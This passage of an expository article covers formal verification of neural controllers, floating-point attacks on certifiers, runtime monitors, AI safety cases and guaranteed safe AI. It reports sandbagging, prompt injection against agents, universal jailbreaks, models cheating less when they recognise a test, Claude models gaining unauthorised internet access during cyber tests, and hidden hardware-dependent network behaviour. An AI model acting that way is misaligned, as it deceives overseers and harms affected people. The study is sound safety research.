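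The samples are also small. A controller that is safe in ten out of ten runs could still crash up to about a quarter of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. Runs with the same controller tend to have similar results, so 70 runs with seven controllers are weaker evidence than 70 runs that each use a different controller. The road test was also less strict than the verified property, because a car that came within 0.3 metres of a wall without touching it counted as safe.

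The cause of the crashes is clearer than the difference between the groups. A shiny surface can deflect a ray so that it never returns, and the sensor reports open space in that direction. The researchers reproduced this in simulation by removing five rays near the turn. The verified DDPG controller that had crashed in all ten real runs was safe in only 24% of simulated runs, while two verified TD3 controllers were safe in 75% and 83%. The researchers could not train a controller to withstand the missing rays using the algorithms they had.

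The proof covered a range of starting states but assumed no sensor error. Allowing for small errors would not have helped, because a missing ray can make a wall one metre away look like five metres of open space while neighbouring rays still measure correctly. A suitable disturbance set would have to specify which rays can disappear, and where.

### Image classifiers: the wrong arithmetic

Computers usually run neural networks in *floating-point* arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes to 0 in the common 32-bit format because that format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. Subtracting 2²⁴ before adding 1 gives 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and that order can change between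 runs.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can make a "verified" property false. They used MIPVerify, which is designed to find either a proof or a counterexample for every property, given enough time. The networks classified handwritten digits and small photographs, and the property was that an image's classification would stay the same if no pixel changed by more than a fixed amount.

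In their attack, they first dim an image until MIPVerify can only just prove the property. They then use the verifier to find the permitted change that brings the image closest to a different classification. Finally, they add random changes of at most 0.0000002, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, until rounding errors change the network's classification. The final image is still within the limits the proof was supposed to cover.

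They tried this on 32 images from each of two collections, using five different routines to run the network, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Successes ranged from 8 of 64 with one routine to 32 of 64 with the fastest but least accurate one. Whether a proof about a network held could therefore depend on the software that ran the network.

The attack searches for images at the edge of what the verifier can prove, so 82 in 320 is not a failure rate for ordinary images. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested ordinary images with a more conservative method, which certifies an image using a bound on how fast the network's output can change. For three normally trained networks and the usual sizes of change to the image, a search found no counterexample for any certified test image.

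Someone who controls the network's weights can create counterexamples even for ordinary images. Murray added a million to the value of every neuron in one layer and subtracted the effect in the next. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered digit network was still 98.3% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found a permitted change that altered the classification. Murray refuted 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates for the two other networks.

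No fixed allowance for rounding error is large enough for every network, so Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of proving the property for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming it only for changes of up to 0.09999. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only on hardware with a certain precision or order of operations, and every verifier they tested missed it. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because the result still describes a network that runs without rounding.

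None of these experiments involved a controller. In a control loop, a robust certificate can treat rounding error as another disturbance. The neural network controller for the heated house keeps the state within 0.7 after one step, and the limit is 1, so rounding would have to contribute 0.3 to break the guarantee. In a small network with ordinary weights, the rounding error is closer to a ten-millionth. But someone still has to establish a bound on this error, and many verifiers do not. Murray lists α,β-CROWN and CORA among the tools that assume exact arithmetic.

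Murray's new certifier calculates the bound and allows for it. On the digit network, this reduced the share of certified images only from 95.7% to 95.5%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the share fell from 46% to 19%, and using measurements from a more precise run of the network raised it to 33%. The guarantee applies to hardware that follows the standard rounding rules.

Other researchers verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that the usual file formats for neural networks leave out details of the calculation, so the few existing studies typically write the network as a C program and verify that. According to Murray, these methods remain limited to small networks, with at most 170,000 parameters in one benchmark, and solve few of that benchmark's problems. Control networks are often much smaller,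 so the approach may suit them better. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for defining, running and verifying a network within the proof assistant Lean. It supports both exact and rounded arithmetic, so users can specify which one a theorem covers.

### Learning the sensor model from real runs

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, returned to the racing car and its missing LiDAR rays. They kept the geometric model of the LiDAR and added a neural network that predicts which rays will be missing, given the car's position and the ideal scan. They trained this network on 115 recorded runs of the real car. A second network, the denoiser, restores the missing distances before the scan reaches the original controller.

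To check the model, they simulated four of the original controllers without the denoiser and compared the results with the real runs.

| Controller | Verified in 2019 | Safe real runs (%) | Safe simulated runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer | no | 80 | 88 |
| TD3, 64 neurons per layer | yes | 90 | 92 |
| TD3, 128 neurons per layer | yes | 90 | 98 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer | no | 0 | 29 |

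Unlike the ideal model, the learned model predicted which controller would do badly. It slightly overestimated how well all four would do, especially the worst. Its average effect on the steering was close to that of the real scans, but at some moments the two differed by the full steering range of 30 degrees.

Verisig then proved that the second controller in the table, with the denoiser, completes the turn safely from a 20-centimetre range of starting positions. The proof required 8,236 pieces, which took about three hours each on average and would have taken 2.8 years on a single processor. Waite and colleagues used all 115 runs for training, so they had no separate recordings to test the model on. They also did not drive the real car with the denoiser.

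The model predicts one pattern of missing rays for each position of the car, so the proof does not cover other patterns that might occur there. The sensor model is more realistic than the one it replaces, but it is still nominal. In a second example, a simulated car that climbs a hill using camera images, Waite and colleagues verified a set of disturbances that includes every level of blur and contrast within stated ranges, as their trained image models represent them.

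### Statistical tests in simulation and transfer to hardware

A designer can also test a controller on many random simulations instead of seeking a proof. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, build this test into training. Their method simulates the controller from random starting states in a region, with random disturbances. If the controller breaks a safety limit or performs too poorly in a run, the method adds that case to the training set and trains the controller further. If no run fails, it enlarges the region and begins again.

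A controller passes when the test establishes, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of random runs would fail. The simplest such test needs 459 random runs without a failure. This count does not depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables, so the method can handle systems too large for a proof.

The researchers applied the method to a cart that balances a pole, which has four state variables, and to a quadrotor, which has twelve. The tested regions were larger than those of a linear controller with a Lyapunov proof, by a factor of 6.14 for the cart and 224 for the quadrotor. If these figures refer to volume, which the method is designed to maximise, both correspond to a region about 57% wider in each dimension.

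They then ran the controllers on real hardware, with and without a powerful fan blowing at it. On the cart without the fan, the learned controller trained with random errors in its measurements and commands settled in less than 2 seconds from all three starting positions. The other learned controller took 14 to 19 seconds, and the linear one took 19 to 20. With the fan on, both learned controllers flew the quadrotor through its course, but the linear controller failed to.

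The linear controller's proof was nominal because it left out everything the linear model did, including the wind. Its failure is not evidence against proofs that include a disturbance set. The statistical test did not show which of the two learned controllers would work better on hardware. Both passed it without a failure, but one settled about ten times as fast as the other on the real cart.

The guarantee applies only to the simulator and to disturbances drawn from the chosen distribution. It limits the average failure rate over the region, so failures could be much more common from some starting states than from others. A failure rate of 1% per run would be far too high for most aircraft. The hardware results are encouraging, but they come from two machines and a few tasks. Curcio and colleagues leave a closer link between statistical verification and real-world guarantees to future work.

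### Monitors that check whether the model still fits

A model that fitted during testing may stop fitting later, for example when someone installs a glass door in the hallway. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) therefore check a proof's assumptions while the system runs. They first verify the system under explicit assumptions, such as a range of starting states and a limit on sensor noise. A *monitor* for each assumption then uses the measurements so far to estimate how likely that assumption is to hold.

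The simplest way to combine the monitors' estimates is to multiply them. If one monitor gives 0.9 and another 0.8, the combined confidence is 0.72. Multiplying treats the assumptions as independent, which is wrong if the same event can violate both. The proof guarantees safety when all the assumptions hold, so a combined estimate that never overstates the chance that they hold never overstates the chance of safety either. It may understate the chance of safety, because a system can stay safe after an assumption fails.

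Ruchkin and colleagues tested this on a car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. They measured how often a monitor gives more confidence to a randomly chosen safe run than to a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing would score 0.5. For the car, the two monitors scored 0.70 and 0.67, and the product of their confidences scored 0.78. For the underwater vehicle, the monitors scored 0.80 and 0.66, and the product scored 0.82.

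Combining the monitors helped, but the combined monitor still ranked about one pair in five in the wrong order. It could also be overconfident. Among runs given similar confidence, the share that were safe was up to about 18 percentage points below its estimate. Squaring the product removed this overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but made the monitor much too pessimistic overall.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a monitor's validity also depends on how the system turns physical states into data. Like the thermostat with the faulty thermometer, the racing car's monitor could fail to detect a sensor fault if it estimates the car's position from the same scan that has lost some of its rays.

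Other monitors recheck the certificate itself. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025), the monitor calculates which states the system could soon reach and verifies a neural certificate, such as a barrier function, only for those states. This is much easier than verifying the whole region in advance, and in a satellite rendezvous test it detected violations with little extra computation. Each check starts from the latest observed state, so errors in the model can build up only over the short period ahead.

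An alarm is useful only if the system still has time to respond, for example by switching to a backup controller or asking a person for help. The racing car moves at up to 2.4 metres per second and scans its surroundings ten times a second, so it travels up to 24 centimetres between scans. If it is heading at top speed straight for a wall 30 centimetres away, a monitor whose confidence takes two more scans to drop will raise the alarm after the crash.

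## What AI safety cases claim, and under which conditions

The proof for the racing car assumed that every laser ray returns, and the researchers could identify that assumption in their sensor model once the car began to crash. A large language model is a neural network trained to produce text, and nobody has a comparable mathematical model of the people who will use it or the software they will connect it to. Developers therefore argue for its safety in ordinary language and support the argument with tests. A safety case sets out this argument and its conditions so that others can check them.

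### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has a *top claim*, such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". An *argument* breaks the top claim into narrower claims, and *evidence* supports the narrowest ones. The case relies on *assumptions* without giving evidence for them, and its *context* is the setting in which the system will operate. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt some part of the case. The developer must answer it or accept it as a remaining risk.

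For the heated house, the top claim might be that the temperature stays within 2.5 degrees of the target. A proof supports the narrower claim that the band |x| ≤ 0.25 is safe for every disturbance up to 0.125. The other narrower claim, that no disturbance at this house exceeds 0.125, needs separate evidence, such as a year of weather records. A defeater is that the thermometer may read three degrees too high.

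### An argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model gives attackers no significant help with cyberattacks. The paper calls this an *inability* argument, because the developer claims that the model is incapable of the harm even without safeguards.

The template first divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which resemble past attacks, and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer lists combinations of an attacker, a method and a target, and tests at least the easiest ones. The template's main example is a person without technical expertise who looks for weaknesses in the software of critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next kind of attacker.

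Testers cannot let the model attack real infrastructure, so they use *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. They also need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises without the model. If non-experts who use the model score below the apprentices, this supports the claim. Testers can also let the model attempt the exercises by itself, since an attacker might build it into an automated program.

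This reasoning from exercises to real attacks depends on two further claims, that the exercises are good predictors of success in real attacks and that the testers have drawn out as much of the model's ability as a real attacker could. Drawing out a model's ability is called *elicitation*. It can fall short because the testers do not try hard enough or because the model deliberately underperforms (*sandbagging*). Under the strictest standard, testers refine the prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and train it further on examples of the task, until more effort brings little improvement.

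The template assumes some claims without evidence. The assumption that every attack is either conventional or novel is harmless, because it is true by definition. But the template also assumes that lack of effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons a test might understate the model's ability, and this could be false.

Goemans and colleagues list several defeaters. Testers may have a commercial incentive to choose exercises that the model does badly on. A state with a private collection of software weaknesses may train the model on better examples than the testers had. To address the second problem, they suggest setting the permitted score low enough that a somewhat better attacker would still stay below the dangerous level. This margin works like the buffer for the trolley, except that nobody can calculate how large it should be.

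The developer has no list of novel attacks to test against, so it instead gives evidence that it will monitor for them, revise the safety case when it finds one, and take the model offline in an emergency. This plan depends on the context, which the template does not specify. For example, the developer cannot take the model offline if users can download it.

### How confident to be in the argument

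*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to this template. This method, described by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises, how strongly the evidence supports those premises, and whether any defeaters remain. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people from outside the company look for defeaters, because developers tend to miss flaws in their own reasoning.

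Assurance 2.0 can also give a probability that the argument supports its top claim. Barrett and colleagues calculated this for a fragment of the cyber template with seven parts that must all be true. To be 95% confident in the fragment, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each part. If the parts are independent, their probabilities multiply, and 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Adding the doubts instead gives nearly the same answer (7 × 0.7% = 4.9%) without assuming independence.

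With 90% confidence in each of the seven parts, which would be respectable for a judgement about future attackers, the product is 48%. A complete safety case has many more parts. With 50 parts at 99% each, the product is about 61%.

A developer can improve these figures by supporting the same claim in several ways. If two independent arguments for a claim each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is only 1%. But if two test results both depend on the model not sandbagging, sandbagging would invalidate both.

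A developer can also be more confident in a weaker claim. It might be much surer that harm above a stated amount has a probability below 1% than that there is no risk at all. Barrett and colleagues therefore distinguish the probability stated in a claim from confidence that the argument for the claim is right. Having 95% confidence in the argument does not show which changes in users or tools would make it fail.

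The probabilities for individual parts are hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues propose using language models instead of a panel of experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce, though they could still be consistently wrong. They conclude that quantifying confidence remains difficult, and they found the exercise useful mainly because it exposed weak points in the argument.

### The critique from safety engineering

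Safety cases date back to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have departed from the practice they borrow from.

Their main objection is that AI developers mostly argue for safety after training, from tests in which the model did nothing dangerous. In established practice, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and update it until the system goes out of service. In it they record the hazards they identified, the design decisions that removed or reduced them, and the risks that remain. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its development, not simply because it did not crash in test flights.

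Feakins and colleagues also question which hazards developers include in safety cases. An influential framework by Clymer and colleagues covers only catastrophes, with billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A fault that usually causes smaller harms might then be missing from the safety case until it causes a very large one.

They also criticise the cyber template for resting its claim about novel attacks directly on evidence, with no argument in between. This gap matters because monitoring and emergency plans show at best that the developer would notice novel attacks and stop them in time, not that the model poses no risk of such attacks. The template's own defeaters cast doubt even on the developer's ability to do this, since harm could spread faster than the developer can respond, and developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product.

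The objection about timing is fair, although evidence from development would probably help less than it does in aerospace. Engineers can calculate much of an engine's behaviour from its design and then check the calculation by testing. No one can calculate from a description of a language model's training how it will respond to a given prompt, so a safety case would still depend heavily on tests even if it included a complete record of development. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect formal methods to struggle with such networks.

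### What the evidence covers

Developers mainly make three kinds of safety claim about a model: that it cannot cause a particular harm, that its safeguards prevent the harm, or that it behaves as intended even when it could cause harm. In every case, they test one version of the model with certain prompts, tools and users, and with limited effort. The table lists the assumptions needed to extend the results to real use.

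| Condition | Model cannot do the harm | Safeguards hold | Model behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The test tasks predict success in real attacks | Future attacks resemble those the testers tried | The test scenarios resemble real situations |
| Effort | No attacker draws out much more ability than the testers did | No attacker spends much more time or skill | A longer search would not find a situation that triggers bad behaviour |
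| Tools | Later software does not make the model much more capable | No tool opens a way around the safeguards | Behaviour stays the same when the model can act and not only write |
| Users | The people in the study are as skilled and determined as real attackers | Users do not share successful attacks | Users do not lead the model into situations that the tests left out |
| Version | Further training adds no dangerous ability | Further training does not weaken the safeguards | Further training does not change the model's aims |

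Tools can change a result even if the model and the prompt stay the same. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares chat systems with *agents*, which can browse the web, run programs and do long tasks. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read, such as an email. A chat system may then produce a misleading answer, but an agent may run unauthorised code or send out private data. Tests of a model's answers in a chat therefore do not establish what it will do with access to a mailbox.

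The evidence already rules out the strongest claim about safeguards, that they cannot be bypassed. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, an announcement from December 2025, describes tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. Its testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they examined. But the time they needed to find a *universal jailbreak*, a general method of bypassing a model's safety rules, rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

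A developer could therefore claim that the safeguards withstand an expert for a certain number of hours. This resembles a margin, with the attacker's time as the size of the disturbance. The margin is weak, however, because once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it immediately. Attacks adapted to a particular safeguard also generally succeed more often than a fixed set of attacks.

Claims about behaviour are the hardest to test, since a model could behave well in every test and badly in some rare situation. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, addresses this problem. It makes eight numbered claims about *misalignment*, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts,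 a separate claim is only that the expected harm is low.

Four narrower claims support the conclusion about pervasive misalignment. They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the training of the models in question, and tests of those models. Including evidence from the models' own training partly answers the objection about timing. Each claim is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them, which works only if they do not share a weakness.

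Tests of earlier and current models may share a source of error. The report lists among its limitations the possibility that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". If models behave better when they recognise a test, both sets of results would be too favourable. The report also acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would make experience with earlier models less useful.

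### When test and use differ

The simplest difference between testing and use is the mix of prompts. Suppose a filter misses 0.1% of harmful requests in ordinary wording and 20% of those in an unusual format. If 1% of the test requests are in that format, the filter misses about 0.3% of the test requests. If attackers later use the format for half their requests, it misses about 10%, although neither the model nor the filter has changed.

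This is an example of *distribution shift*, which *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines as a difference between the probability distributions of two sets of data. If only the mix of inputs changes, testers who know the new mix can correct their estimate by reweighting the test cases. In the example, each request in the unusual format would count 50 times. But reweighting can't provide information about inputs that were missing from the test.

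When a model can recognise tests, those tests may contain few cases in which it believes the situation is real. If it suspects a test every time, its good behaviour may be evidence only about how it behaves in tests.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 test cases and the model never misbehaves, but in 960 cases it considers that it might be in a test. If all 1,000 cases are informative about real use, then at 95% confidence the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If only the other 40 are informative, the failure rate could be as high as 7% at the same confidence level. The right upper bound could lie anywhere between these figures, because a model may consider that it is being tested and still behave as it normally would.

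Anthropic's own audits offer some evidence on whether such suspicions affect behaviour, and cheema (2026) discusses the results in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the network's internal states reviewed each test transcript, and a judge then scored it. The judge scored 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 as cases where the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

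An informal experiment suggests that the change can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), another LessWrong post, describes a test of Claude models on a task that allowed cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line that called the task part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The post calls the work very tentative, and the experiment covered one sentence and one kind of task. Still, a developer who had tested only with that sentence would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating almost fivefold.

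Testers can also be wrong about their test conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected the models to the open internet. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, as is usual in such tests. The incidents therefore give little information about those safeguards, but they make it hard to argue that these models lack the ability to break into real systems.

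*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreates in simulation the situation from a separate incident in AISI's own testing. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Good behaviour deserves more caution, because a model may behave well only because it recognises a test.

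### Stating the conditions

Developers of automated vehicles state the conditions for safe use as an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A robotaxi's domain might be the streets of one city, at up to 60 kilometres per hour, without snow. If it begins to snow, the vehicle needs to detect this and stop somewhere safe. The safety claim applies only within the domain, and the developer needs evidence that covers the whole domain, so test drives on dry roads are not enough if the domain includes rain.

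Language models usually have a much wider domain. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an early safety case for a widely used system that people can interact with in an open-ended way. A developer can narrow the domain by limiting who may use the model, which tools it can reach and whether anyone can download it, but limiting what people write to it is much harder.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for providers of the most advanced models to allow for uncertainty with a *safety margin*. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting.

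Under Measure 4.1, developers define measurable levels of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and use them to decide whether its risks are acceptable. In that decision they must include a margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" and takes into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" of three things:

- the sources of risk, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment
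- the assessment itself, for example if testers did not draw out the model's full ability
- the safety measures, for example if someone circumvents or disables them

These are departures from the conditions of the test, so the margin serves a similar purpose to one in control theory. But the code specifies no unit or minimum size for it. Suppose a model becomes unacceptable at a score of 60% on a set of cyber tasks, and the developer measures 45%. The 15-point gap is enough if better software later adds 10 points, but not if further training adds 20. A reader cannot tell from the score alone which of these the developer has allowed for.

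Other parts of the code require some of this information. Under Measure 7.2, a developer's report must detail the margins and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification "would no longer hold". Measure 7.3 requires the developer to give the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", but does not define how much pressure they must withstand. Its examples of possible safeguards include techniques that give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, which is the aim of the research programme called guaranteed safe AI.

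## Formal guarantees proposed for general AI systems

The EU code lets developers choose their own safety margins. Researchers in guaranteed safe AI instead want to prove safety mathematically, as control engineers do, but for systems with much broader tasks than holding a temperature. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues introduced the term for a family of such proposals. They argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence because testers miss serious failures. For example, testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

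A guaranteed safe AI system comes with three things:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the world model describes, or gives a bound on the probability that it does not

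In control terms, the AI system is the controller and the world model is the model of the plant. The verifier can check each output before it takes effect, so it does not have to analyse the AI system itself, which can be a neural network that nobody understands. For instance, if an AI system plans the operation of a power grid, the verifier could try to prove that a plan will not overload any line, and reject the plan if it finds no proof.

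### Where uncertainty about the world enters

In the formal definition, a world model takes the state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The guarantee is nominal if the set contains one distribution and robust if it contains many.

Suppose an AI system in a hospital orders the wrong dose in 1% of cases, and a nurse checks every order. If the nurse misses 5% of wrong orders in the world model, the probability of a wrong dose reaching a patient is 0.05%. If the model allows any miss rate from 0 to 30%, the verifier has to use the worst case, 30%, and the bound is 0.3%. The first guarantee accounts for chance, but it is nominal because, like an LQG design, it assumes that the model is exact. The second is robust because it holds for every miss rate up to 30%.

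The definition of "guaranteed safe" allows both nominal and robust guarantees, so the label does not show which kind a system has. Dalrymple and colleagues prefer robust guarantees. They want world models to overestimate the range of possible effects where feasible. They also suggest modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier check the specification for each one.

They also give a simple way to account for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps and ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 37%. To raise it to 99%, ε must be about 0.00001, and establishing that with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent test steps with no model errors.

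### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that no one will obtain strong guarantees about AI systems in the physical world in the near term. One example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the landing software but proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

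The threats that most concern AI safety researchers involve human bodies and minds, which are much harder to model than a spacecraft. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating years of activity in a body of about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell far simpler than a human one.

Dickson is right about exact prediction, but a guarantee does not require it. To prove that a car can stop in time, an engineer needs a lower limit on its deceleration, not a detailed model of the road. Similarly, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If a machine makes only sequences from an approved list, its designers can prove this without simulating a body. Biologists would still have to decide what goes on the list, and the machine would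 reject many harmless sequences.

The objection is much stronger where no useful limit exists. If a world model covers everything people might do with a chatbot's answers, it includes misuse of almost any technical answer, so only a chatbot that refuses technical questions can be proved safe. A narrower model would permit more answers, but it would require evidence that no user acts outside it. Some defenders of guaranteed safe AI concede that the approach suits chatbots poorly.

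Dalrymple and colleagues reply that sufficiently accurate models must be possible if AI is dangerous at all, since an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably only if it can predict the world. But a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong, not just the one working plan that an attacker needs. The system's predictions may also depend on millions of weights that nobody can audit.

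Dickson's argument about measurement is weaker, because a guarantee doesn't need complete measurements. These are out of reach for a person, since Google researchers took years to map a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. But a guarantee can cover a set of starting states, so a measurement only has to show that the real state is in that set. Measurement becomes a serious obstacle when small differences between starting states grow quickly, because the set of states the system might reach soon becomes too large to be useful.

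Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine they are using is the one the proof covers. Inspectors can check this for an aircraft, at some cost, but a user can't check it for a chatbot on a distant server. This is a problem because one benefit Dalrymple and colleagues hope for is that companies or countries that distrust each other could rely on the same proof.

### Whether the difficulty has only moved

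In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects that proving safety relative to a world model has only moved the original problem "around a bit", because someone must still show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why.

These proposals do move the difficulty elsewhere, but so does robust control. Dahleh and colleagues accounted for the flexing of their beam with a bound on the model's error, which helped because engineers can measure such a bound. Moving the difficulty is worthwhile when the new question is easier to answer, as it may be for a power grid, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the error in a model of human conversation.

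Hatfield-Dodds also thinks the weights of language models are impossible to verify, since even a small model has a few billion of them. No network in the 2026 competition for verifiers came close to that size. Defenders answer that engineers should design systems to be verifiable rather than try to verify existing ones. Engineers could leave the neural network unverified and check its outputs, or have it write ordinary software and a proof that the software is correct.

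Designing for verification is a good answer to the objection about weights. It also helps with a problem of computational difficulty. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. No known method solves every large case of an NP-complete problem efficiently, but a designer can choose systems with manageable proofs. Designers still need a world model, because a proof that a program sends exactly the message its author intended does not establish what the recipient will do with it. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that ordinary software can replace machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

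### Whether monitors can detect a wrong model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is wrong, and switching to a trustworthy backup if any appear. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or enter a safe mode. A shorter period is easier to verify because less can happen in it.

Every robust guarantee has a condition, and a monitor checks whether that condition still holds. This answers some critics' objection that a real guarantee would need no monitor. A more serious problem is that the monitor, like the thermostat's alarm, gives a warning only after the error has occurred. A power grid operator may still have time to switch to a backup plan, but switching off an AI agent that has already emailed someone's private data to a stranger does not undo the disclosure.

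### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put these ideas into practice through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, the original version of early 2024 aimed to show that the most capable AI systems could be economically valuable in safety-critical fields.

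ARIA had planned to fund a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning abilities that this required. It stopped the selection process in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explained that it now expected many of these abilities to arrive soon without its help, because general-purpose models were improving quickly.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Nora Ammann, is moving towards applications in 2026. Its web page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely starting points. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. The projects' aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

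A good world model is easiest to obtain in these fields, because a program or chip design already describes most of what matters precisely. But the model can still leave out physical properties of the hardware, which Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have exploited to break into formally verified systems. The eight projects should show whether AI can make proofs cheap enough for ordinary products. They will provide much less evidence on whether anyone can model people or societies, which is what Dickson mainly doubts. Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs sooner than with world models, and ARIA's choice of projects is consistent with that.

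### Proposals to apply control theory to AI

Two 2025 papers propose applying control theory to AI systems. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that formal optimal control should be central to alignment research. Perrier divides an AI system into ten layers, from physical hardware to its effects on society, and asks what people can measure and adjust in each.

A worked example connects two of the layers, training and behaviour. The state w is the list of the model's weights. Training changes the weights by a chosen amount u at each step, plus random noise ξ:

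w⁺ = w − u + ξ.

A safety score y, such as a measure of toxicity, is a weighted sum of the weights plus measurement noise v:

y = cᵀw + v.

Perrier then applies an LQG controller, which estimates the weights from the score and corrects them.

Perrier calls this a toy model. It treats the weights as unknown and c, the relationship between weights and behaviour, as known. This reverses the situation of a real model's developer, who can read every weight but does not know how the weights produce the model's behaviour. The controller's optimality is nominal because it depends on c being exactly right. Doyle's counterexample shows that an LQG controller may tolerate almost no error of this kind.

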